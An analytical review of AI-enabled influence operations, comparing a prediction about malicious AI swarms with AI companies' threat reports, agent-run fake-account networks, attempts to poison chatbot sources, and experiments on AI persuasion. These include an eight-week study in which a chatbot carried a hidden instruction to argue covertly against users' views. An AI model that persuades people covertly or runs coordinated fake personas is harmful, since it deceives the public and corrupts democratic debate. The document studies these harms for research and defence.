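Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predicted in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of cooperating agents could infiltrate communities and fake agreement faster and more cheaply than human staff. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. The 22 co-authors include Filippo Menczer, who helped build the Indiana model of fake accounts, and Nicholas Christakis, who helped run the large seeding trial in Honduras.

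In their account, agents could map a social network, find communities vulnerable to a message and win followers there with appeals that fit each community's beliefs. The agents could also fake a consensus. If accounts posing as a nurse, a pensioner and a football fan all complain about the same minister, a reader may think the complaint is widespread, although one operator runs all three. This tactic would suit messages that people accept only after hearing them from several sources.

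Schroeder and colleagues don't expect swarms to depend on hubs, because agents could work at the edges of a network, where mobilisation often begins. But they also describe how swarms could make real hubs more valuable. Once machine-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and fame to decide whom to trust. Attention would then shift towards celebrities, politicians and big brands, giving operators more reason to approach them.

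The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign has been cited as an example of the limits of human staff, who cost more than software and test fewer versions of a message. But more tweets alone would not have helped the agency much, since most of the exposure was among people who already supported Trump. AI agents would also have to be better than the agency's staff at finding undecided voters.

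The predicted harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the prediction to Africa, where several of the operations described below were active.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report has enough detail to compare the prediction with what operators did. The table lists the report's nine cases, starting with those rated highest on the Breakout Scale.

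| Operation | Route to an audience | Scale | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio station in Bangui | A station that the operation's backers had founded, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Daily broadcasts | Four |
| Iranian state bodies | Channels linked to the Revolutionary Guards, and invented personas | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories from one operator | Three |
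| Emirati officials | Fake influencer accounts, a front human-rights group and speakers at the United Nations | About 300 accounts | Three |
| French advertising agency | Fake news sites, matching X accounts and fake commenters | About 70 sites, 8,913 articles and more than 300 accounts | Two |
| Platform aimed at Malaysian voters | Fake X accounts and a fake news site | More than 1,000 accounts | Two |
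| People's Mojahedin | The movement's own broadcasters, Instagram accounts and an impersonated activist | More than 500 channels searched for people to profile | Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | Fake grassroots accounts and local influencers on X | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| Writers for Russian state media | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Four Claude accounts | None given |

Most of these operators used outlets they had built or already controlled. Only the Emirati and Kenyan cases show clear signs that the operators tried to work through prominent people outside the operation.

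The French agency and the radio station had very different results. The agency's sites averaged about 127 articles each and together published in about 20 languages. Its software rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic found little engagement from real readers and no evidence that the material had spread beyond the network. The station in Bangui had a frequency, a daily schedule and an existing audience. Telegram channels and local outlets repeated its material. The operator also arranged airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists.

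This comparison doesn't prove that one hub is worth more than 70 websites. Anthropic banned the agency before its sites could build an audience, whereas the station had been on the air for years. Anthropic also doesn't say how many people listen to the station. The Wagner Group had created the station, so it would probably have broadcast pro-Russian material even without Claude. Claude made that material cheaper to produce and did much of the office work. It wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored the staff's articles, and recommended whom to dismiss.

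Across all nine cases, Anthropic found that most content drew little or no authentic engagement, and that authentic reach was widest where state media distributed the content. It cites FM radio, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television as examples. In the case studies, however, the satellite and shortwave radio belonged to the exiled Iranian opposition, not to a state. Wide reach may therefore depend as much on having an established broadcaster as on having a government's backing.

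An item from a large outlet can still reach a small audience. Anthropic matched one Claude-written text to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and another to a text that had aired on Russian television or radio. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into articles, which several outlets then echoed. Readers could easily have mistaken the repetition for independent confirmation. For an operator who already has several outlets, this is a simpler way to fake multiple sources than running a swarm.

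In the middle categories, a higher rating does not necessarily mean a larger audience. The Bangladeshi operation was in Category Three because its videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those accounts. An operation with a million real readers on one platform could receive a lower rating than one with hardly any readers on three.

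### How closely the operations resembled swarms

Several operators had some of the components of a swarm. The People's Mojahedin network used a shared AI agent with long-term memory, so it could keep producing content without a person directing every session. The operator linked to Emirati officials gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a file of instructions that kept its mission the same across hundreds of sessions. In Bangladesh, one person's software requested stories in fixed batches, and a second program could schedule videos a month ahead.

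The coordination was often clumsy. On 11 September 2025 the French agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which helped Anthropic spot the network. In June 2026 accounts in the Emirati operation posted near-identical graphics under a single hashtag. Agents in a true swarm would have varied the timing and the material.

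The operators profiled people extensively but, as far as Anthropic's cases show, did little to map who influenced whom. The platform aimed at Malaysia combined census data with millions of voter records to sort people across all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The People's Mojahedin network grouped Iranians by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, and analysed about 52,000 messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people. This information might help an operator decide what to tell someone, but it does not show how many others that person could convince.

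The same network came closest to infiltrating a community. It impersonated an activist and gained the trust of people who thought they knew who was writing to them. This gave it a large advantage over a stranger's account, but the method depends on one real person's contacts and cannot easily grow to thousands of conversations. Anthropic could not confirm how much authentic engagement the network's other accounts attracted.

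The Emirati case involved more prominent targets. Besides the files on members of the European Parliament and journalists, the operator wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council. It was meant to sound like independent evidence from Sudan, and neither speech was to mention the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony as delivered in a live session in its summary of trends, but in the case study it could not confirm that any of the testimony had reached its intended audience.

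### Scholars' names without their audiences

Campaigns can also gain credibility by claiming the support of trusted people without asking them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website listed prominent scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia.

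OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong author's name, such as a report on migration attributed to an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT did not write these articles. The operators, who very likely worked from Russia, used it mainly for social media posts promoting the site and for replies to real users on Substack, a newsletter platform.

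At least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, appeared on the site but had not heard of the institute, according to the council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, denied being a partner. The institute disputed press coverage of the case in an unsigned statement but did not address UNICEF's denial. Its website stayed online. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real sites that host academic research.

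The campaign's posts typically got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. But the operators also worked on a set of Telegram channels that had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three.

The Indonesian vaccination trial suggests why famous names achieved so little here. In the trial, a celebrity's name increased the response to a message, but the message also appeared on the celebrity's account or spread from it. The Burke Institute used famous names without access to those people's accounts, so Fukuyama's readers would not have seen its articles unless they found the site some other way. The names might still help convince a journalist or conference organiser who looked the institute up. OpenAI found traces suggesting that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions,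 but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

### False fronts and the people who repeated their claims

In October 2026, OpenAI gave two other operations much higher ratings. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls them "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America, and "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian one that placed articles under the names of invented journalists. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated Dark Clark 5 out of 6 and Bogus Bylines 4. Few of the company's earlier cases had scored above 2.

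The Dark Clark operation was named after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly led a think tank called the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). It hired local researchers, who apparently didn't know that Russians controlled it. They produced most of its material themselves and interviewed experts. An expert who would refuse to talk to a Russian official might talk freely to a local researcher, so the front gave the operators access to knowledgeable people as well as a respectable name.

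The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, though it also took up local disputes. Three of its efforts got a public response.

| What the operation spread or staged | Who responded | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit people to fight for Ukraine | Lupa Media | Reported that the claim was false |
| A fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia, in which a water company employee said the government would cut off water to La Paz | The Bolivian government | Issued a denial |
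| School activities in Peru that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews | A Peruvian outlet, a Polish outlet and then a Polish member of the European Parliament | Reported on a school event; the politician suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entry |

Like the fact-checks that Operation Overload provoked, the first two responses publicised the claims but told people they were false. A government may also have good reason to deny a rumour about the water supply before many people have heard it, so the denial doesn't show how far the rumour had spread.

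The Peruvian case differed because it involved a real event. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into organising the activities. A Peruvian outlet, Extra, confirmed that one such event took place. The Polish report about it therefore described something that had happened, and the politician, a far-right member with an evident interest in the subject, could react sincerely. The operation only had to create an event that such a person would want to talk about, so it did not need to persuade the politician.

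OpenAI's evidence includes reports that the operatives wrote to their superiors with ChatGPT. Because the operatives sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, OpenAI also looked for outside signs of impact. It found that campaigns to place stories in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts. This agrees with Anthropic's finding about broadcasters, and it concerns operators who did not own the outlets.

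Still, one success can earn an operation a high rating. If an operation tried fifty stories and a politician reacted to one, that reaction could put it in Category Five even if the other forty-nine went unnoticed. The member of the European Parliament may also have said similar things about Bandera before, and nobody surveyed Poles or Peruvians to see whether their views of Ukraine had changed.

The Iranian operation had less effect than its rating might suggest. It used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The articles drew few comments or reactions. NPR cites an NBC News finding that the British outlet Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of them. Another persona posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but in a community section where anyone can publish without staff review.

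Where editors chose to publish the articles, the operation had used AI to get past people whose job includes judging writers. Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told NPR that the model helped the Iranians write authentic-looking articles that legitimate outlets accepted, and that such an operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. This case is better evidence than Tenet Media or Overload that good machine writing is valuable to influence operations.

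The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI or the outlets had published the number of rejections. If the personas offered 200 articles to get 100 into print, editors accepted half of them, but if they offered 5,000, editors accepted only 2 per cent and the operation succeeded through persistence. A language model makes both approaches practical. An article in a small outlet may also reach fewer people than a popular account's post, so even a high acceptance rate would not prove that editors were the best targets.

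In May 2024, none of the first five operations that OpenAI disclosed had scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Ben Nimmo, who created the scale and was then investigating such operations for OpenAI, said in comments that LAist published that AI helped with volume and translation but did not solve the main distribution problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way.

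The October cases support that view, because both operations made progress by finding others to distribute their stories. AI does not account for the whole rise in ratings. Tricking a school into holding an event does not require a language model, and the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports. AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work.

### Networks that agents ran

The operations closest to a swarm used models that anyone can download. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used Chinese open models to run hundreds of agents. The agents set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. American officials and researchers considered these among the first known cases in which agents built on Chinese models handled nearly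 every stage of a campaign. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) summarises the findings.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary people in large American cities, posted popular memes and criticised the Republican Party. Together they had nearly 80,000 followers, though that total may include other fake accounts and count some real users more than once. The average celebrity in the Indonesian trial had more than three times as many followers.

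These accounts tagged journalists and politicians, which is a simple form of hub targeting. The reports do not say whether any of those people replied or repeated a claim. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar tactic, in which accounts from China posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer whose content criticised the United States. OpenAI thought this was new. It takes little effort because the influencer already holds the desired opinion and the operator only has to provide an appreciative audience. Praise might lead the influencer to post more often on the subject, but it would be hard to tell whether they would have done so anyway.

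One of the Israeli campaigns shows that some automated accounts achieve little. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, gave agents control of accounts that commented on posts about Israel's coming election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), a co-founder said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents were not very successful. The company denies running influence campaigns and calls the project defensive research, which gives it a reason to play down the effect. Still, the failure of about nine in ten accounts suggests that scaling up costs more than the price of generating text implies.

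The Times called the campaigns relatively crude. The agents created accounts, posted and coordinated with little human help, which supports the part of the prediction about automation. There is much less evidence from these campaigns that agents can find the influential people in a community and win them over. Later networks may be better at this, since Meta reported in August 2026 that AI is now part of automated systems that can produce, adapt and distribute content.

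### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe more ambitious targeting. Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discussed the leak with Vanderbilt University researchers on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*. Lawfare's summary describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. It also mentions operations aimed at the 2020 protests in Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election.

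A GoLaxy profile of a political figure shows that the company was interested in that person. The profile might be preparation for a persuasive message, but it could also be part of an intelligence file or a demonstration for a government client. To show that GoLaxy had used a profile for persuasion, researchers would need to find a message or persona produced by its system and show that it reached the politician or people around them. They would need separate evidence to show that the politician then repeated a claim.

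Some evidence suggests GoLaxy did more than collect information. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) says the company "seems to be" using generative AI to build operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording is cautious because the evidence comes from the company's internal documents. Any work on the Hong Kong protests in 2020 would also predate ChatGPT by two years, so it would be weak evidence of what current language models add.

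Companies that sell influence have good reason to exaggerate. The Istanbul firm behind the Malaysian platform advertised a "military-grade" system, and its dashboards reported that the system had generated millions of views for one official's account. Anthropic could not verify those figures and found no evidence that the operation had spread to authentic communities. GoLaxy's documents may describe its abilities more accurately, but they are better evidence of what the company planned or offered than of what it achieved.

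### Chatbots as targets

Some operations try to plant claims in the sources that chatbots use. A popular chatbot resembles a network hub in that a single system answers a very large number of people. Schroeder and colleagues point to Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of domains. Its sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests that the operators built them for the software that collects text for language models, although a propaganda site that had simply failed would also have few visitors. There is some evidence that such efforts succeed. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that language models occasionally link directly to websites and social media posts that belong to foreign operations. Occasional links do not suggest a large effect, and a chatbot may have found the page in a web search without having learned anything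 from it in training, or may cite it in order to reject the claim. There is good evidence that operators are trying this and that chatbots link to some of their pages, but only weak evidence that users have changed their minds as a result.

### What AI companies see and miss

Anthropic and OpenAI can see an operator's plans, drafts and lists of targets, so their reports are unusually useful for studying how campaigns target network hubs. An archive of removed tweets would not include a file on a member of parliament or a pitch to an editor. But the companies cannot tell whether the politician read a message or the editor replied unless the operator later discusses it with the model.

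Companies also often step in early, which makes operations look less effective than they would have been. Suppose 6 of 20 operations would have got a story into the mainstream media, but a company stops half of the 20 before they publish anything. The company would then report about three successes out of 20, or 15 per cent, instead of 30 per cent. The French agency's low engagement is therefore weak evidence that its approach would have failed.

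Other kinds of selection have the opposite effect. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and it began investigating the station in Bangui after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner. Such tips tend to concern operations that have already reached people. There are also few cases. Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026. OpenAI described nine in four reports between February and October: four in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), two in June, one in August and two in October. The two sets may overlap, since a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator.

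Operators also divide their work between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for another company's video generator. The operator in Bangladesh similarly used Claude to write image prompts. Each company then sees only part of the operation and may judge the whole by that part.

Open models create a larger gap, because when an operator downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer receives no prompts and has no account to ban. Intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers had to trace the agent-run networks from the outside. AI companies may therefore be least able to describe the most automated operations, and the absence of such operations from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports would not mean that swarms are rare.

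The reports also do not establish whether better production changes opinions. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can raise both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

In her Council on Foreign Relations article, Jessica Brandt calls for AI companies to publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies have done. Regular reports would be less skewed toward striking cases and would give outside researchers more leads. They would be more useful if they included the number of editors, journalists and influencers each operation tried to approach. A company that has the draft messages could often count these attempts, even when it cannot see who replied.

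## Experiments on how well AI persuades, and whom it was tested on

Threat reports rarely show whether anyone changed their mind, but randomised experiments can. Tens of thousands of people have taken part, and the results leave little doubt that current models can persuade people. But nearly all the participants were ordinary adults paid for their time, so the experiments provide much less evidence about opinion leaders and network hubs.

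### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, adults recruited online in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political subject.

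The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
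| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved opinion by about 13 points, and no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. During coaching, debaters could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

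The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only matched the coached debaters. A campaign that relies on short social media replies would therefore lose much of this advantage. But an AI that matches a coached champion could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

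In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

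### Facts, training and personal data

The largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

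Evidence from Canada's 2025 election partly supports this. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, made participants 7.2 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the gain was only 2.5 points. The same restriction did not significantly change the effect of a chatbot arguing for his opponent, Mark Carney.

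Extra training can make up for a model's small size. The 2025 study used thousands of earlier conversations to train a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. By comparison, training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points. An operator who runs a downloaded model could add a second model like this without the developer knowing.

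Personal data helped surprisingly little. Giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Some operators keep much more detailed files, such as those Anthropic discovered about members of the European Parliament. Knowing a politician's voting record and past disputes might help more than knowing a stranger's age and party, but these experiments did not test that.

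The most persuasive versions were also the least accurate. In the 2025 study, the AI that combined the most effective models, prompts and training moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Most participants didn't notice the errors. In the debater study, whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. A journalist who checks three of 37 claims would have a good chance of finding a false one, so this way of arguing may work less well on people who check facts for a living.

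The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial change remained after a month. When participants in the debater study returned after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading matters a lot to an operator who wants votes in an election months away, but less to one targeting a hub, who only has to stay convinced long enough to publish something.

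### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had agreed to a conversation about a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

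In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. It was supposed to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot for the same eight weeks without this instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

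The one open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of covert argument. Velez and colleagues also measured the effects on a hypothetical vote on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The 21 points measure how many people crossed the line between supporting the payment and not supporting it, whereas the 13 points in the debater study measure how far the average person moved. By the second measure, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points out of 100, so the two studies agree closely.

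Part of the gap between covert and open persuasion arose because basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because conversations about jobs and money give a chatbot chances to raise it. Five weeks in, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, the chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it. Low exposure can't explain the whole gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

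The arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Making more arguments did not seem to persuade people more. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings received over twice as many arguments as people with few openings, but their opinions moved no further.

Timing probably contributed too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas a covert argument might have been weeks old when they measured its effect. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14. Those people were not randomly selected, so this estimate only roughly indicates how much of the effect fades.

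Secrecy by itself does not seem to prevent persuasion. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed the chatbot to defend social media's effect on mental health, then paid participants to discuss social media with it. Participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as far as in the covert trial. But hiding the aim does limit how forcefully a model can promote something. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 55.5 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted products labelled as sponsored, compared with 40.7 per cent when the chatbot was instructed to conceal its intent.

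Covert persuasion can also drive away a company's users. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Getting exposure is harder for an influence operation, which usually has to start a conversation with someone who didn't ask for one.

### Which participants changed their minds

People who start out opposed tend to move furthest, partly because they have more room to move on the scale. The most persuasive combination in the 2025 study moved them by an estimated 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 across all participants. In the debater study, 48 per cent of initial opponents who talked to the AI ended up supporting the policy, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

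The evidence is mixed on whether people with strong views, as distinct from opposing ones, are harder to persuade. Velez and colleagues found that the covert effect did not depend on how extreme a person's view was. The open conversation may have worked slightly less well on people with more extreme views, though that result depended on the method of analysis. People loyal to a party could still be persuaded. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the think tank AEI, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

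Knowledge of the subject is the closest these studies come to measuring expertise. In the debater study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This doesn't show that informed people resist AI, because the lead also depends on how well the human persuaders did. For example, the leads would be the same if the AI moved both groups by 13 points while human persuaders moved the less informed group by 6.0 and the better informed group by 7.6.

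The debate champions and canvassers took part as persuaders, so the study does not show how easily a chatbot could change a champion's mind. None of these experiments specifically recruited journalists, officials or influencers as the people to be persuaded.

The participants were volunteers. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Of those they randomised, 83 per cent had voted in 2024, compared with 72 per cent of all registered voters in the three states. The researchers expect the people who raise politics with chatbots to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change. Political opinion leaders probably resemble them in that respect.

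### Letters to state legislators

An earlier experiment did involve officials. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed 32,398 letters to about 7,200 American state legislators. They describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote some of the letters, both left-leaning and right-leaning, on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, wrote the rest using the students' letters as examples.

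The response rate for the machine-written letters was only 2 per cent lower than for the students' letters. On gun control and health care, the rates were almost identical. Legislators answered the machine-written letters less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but the gap was still only about 4 per cent. Some letters contained mistakes that a current model would be less likely to make. One came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father, and at least one legislator became suspicious.

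Kreps and Kriner used replies from legislators' offices to measure whether a letter seemed to come from a real constituent. A reply is not evidence of persuasion, because an office may answer a letter whose argument the legislator rejects or already agreed with. To test persuasion, researchers would need to know the legislator's position before and after the letter, or compare the votes and public statements of legislators who received different letters.

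Letters can influence a politician who finds none of them convincing because, as Kreps and Kriner point out, politicians use their mail to judge what the public cares about. Two hundred letters about water bills may persuade a legislator that the issue could cost votes, even if every letter is badly argued. For this to work, the letters have to look genuine and appear to come from different people, which GPT-3 could nearly manage in 2020. Today's models write better, but legislators' staff have more reason to doubt what they receive, so the response rates may no longer hold.

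### Whether persuaded people persuade others

There is very little direct evidence on how often people persuaded by AI repeat the message, or whether they persuade anyone else when they do. None of the experiments described here tracked whom participants talked to afterward or measured their friends' opinions.

The nearest substitute is research on whether AI can get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation made participants 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, which is very effective at changing opinions, was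 the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate relationship between changing opinions and getting signatures.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern during the American election. A chatbot that favoured Harris made her supporters say they were more likely to vote, but had no significant effect on whether Trump's supporters planned to. If repeating a message works like signing a petition, people who have only just changed their minds will be the least likely to pass it on. An operator would then do better to encourage a sympathetic commentator than to convert a hostile one. Russia's choice of commentators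 for Tenet Media fits that approach, though money was involved there. A commentator who changes sides in public may also lose followers, whereas signing a petition takes a minute and attracts little attention.

A preprint, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, gives another reason to doubt that converts become advocates. Conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI could make anyone more confident. Someone who begins to doubt an old opinion may stop defending it without arguing for a new one, which could satisfy an operator who wants a critic to go quiet but would not start a cascade.

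However, Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to share an opposing argument if they thought it came from an AI. Willingness to share is weaker evidence than actual sharing, and a covert operation posing as human would not get this benefit.

Seeing someone else be persuaded can also make people easier to persuade. In an experiment by Sasaki (2025), *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, a participant and a second AI agent listened to the same persuader. Participants changed their minds more when the second agent accepted the argument and less when it resisted. This resembles the reinforcement that complex contagions need, but the second agent was software following the experiment's design, rather than a friend who had been persuaded first and then tried to convince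 the participant.

### What average effects leave open about hubs

Hubs are so rare that their reactions hardly affect an average. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has a large following. A random sample of 76,977 people, the size of the largest study here, would include about eight of them. If a chatbot moved everyone else by 13 points, the average would stay within about a thousandth of a point of 13 whether those eight didn't move at all or moved twice as far.

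Either result is plausible. Commentators and politicians have stated their views publicly, regularly hear from lobbyists and may have staff who check claims. But they need a steady supply of material, and a well-researched message could save them a day's work. Small news outlets accepted articles from Iran's invented journalists, although an editor can accept an article without agreeing with it.

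Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments that pay people to have the conversation largely guarantee the first step, which hides how hard it may be to get people to listen without payment. People who resent being approached by an AI can end the conversation at once, but most such research ignores whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate, according to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*.

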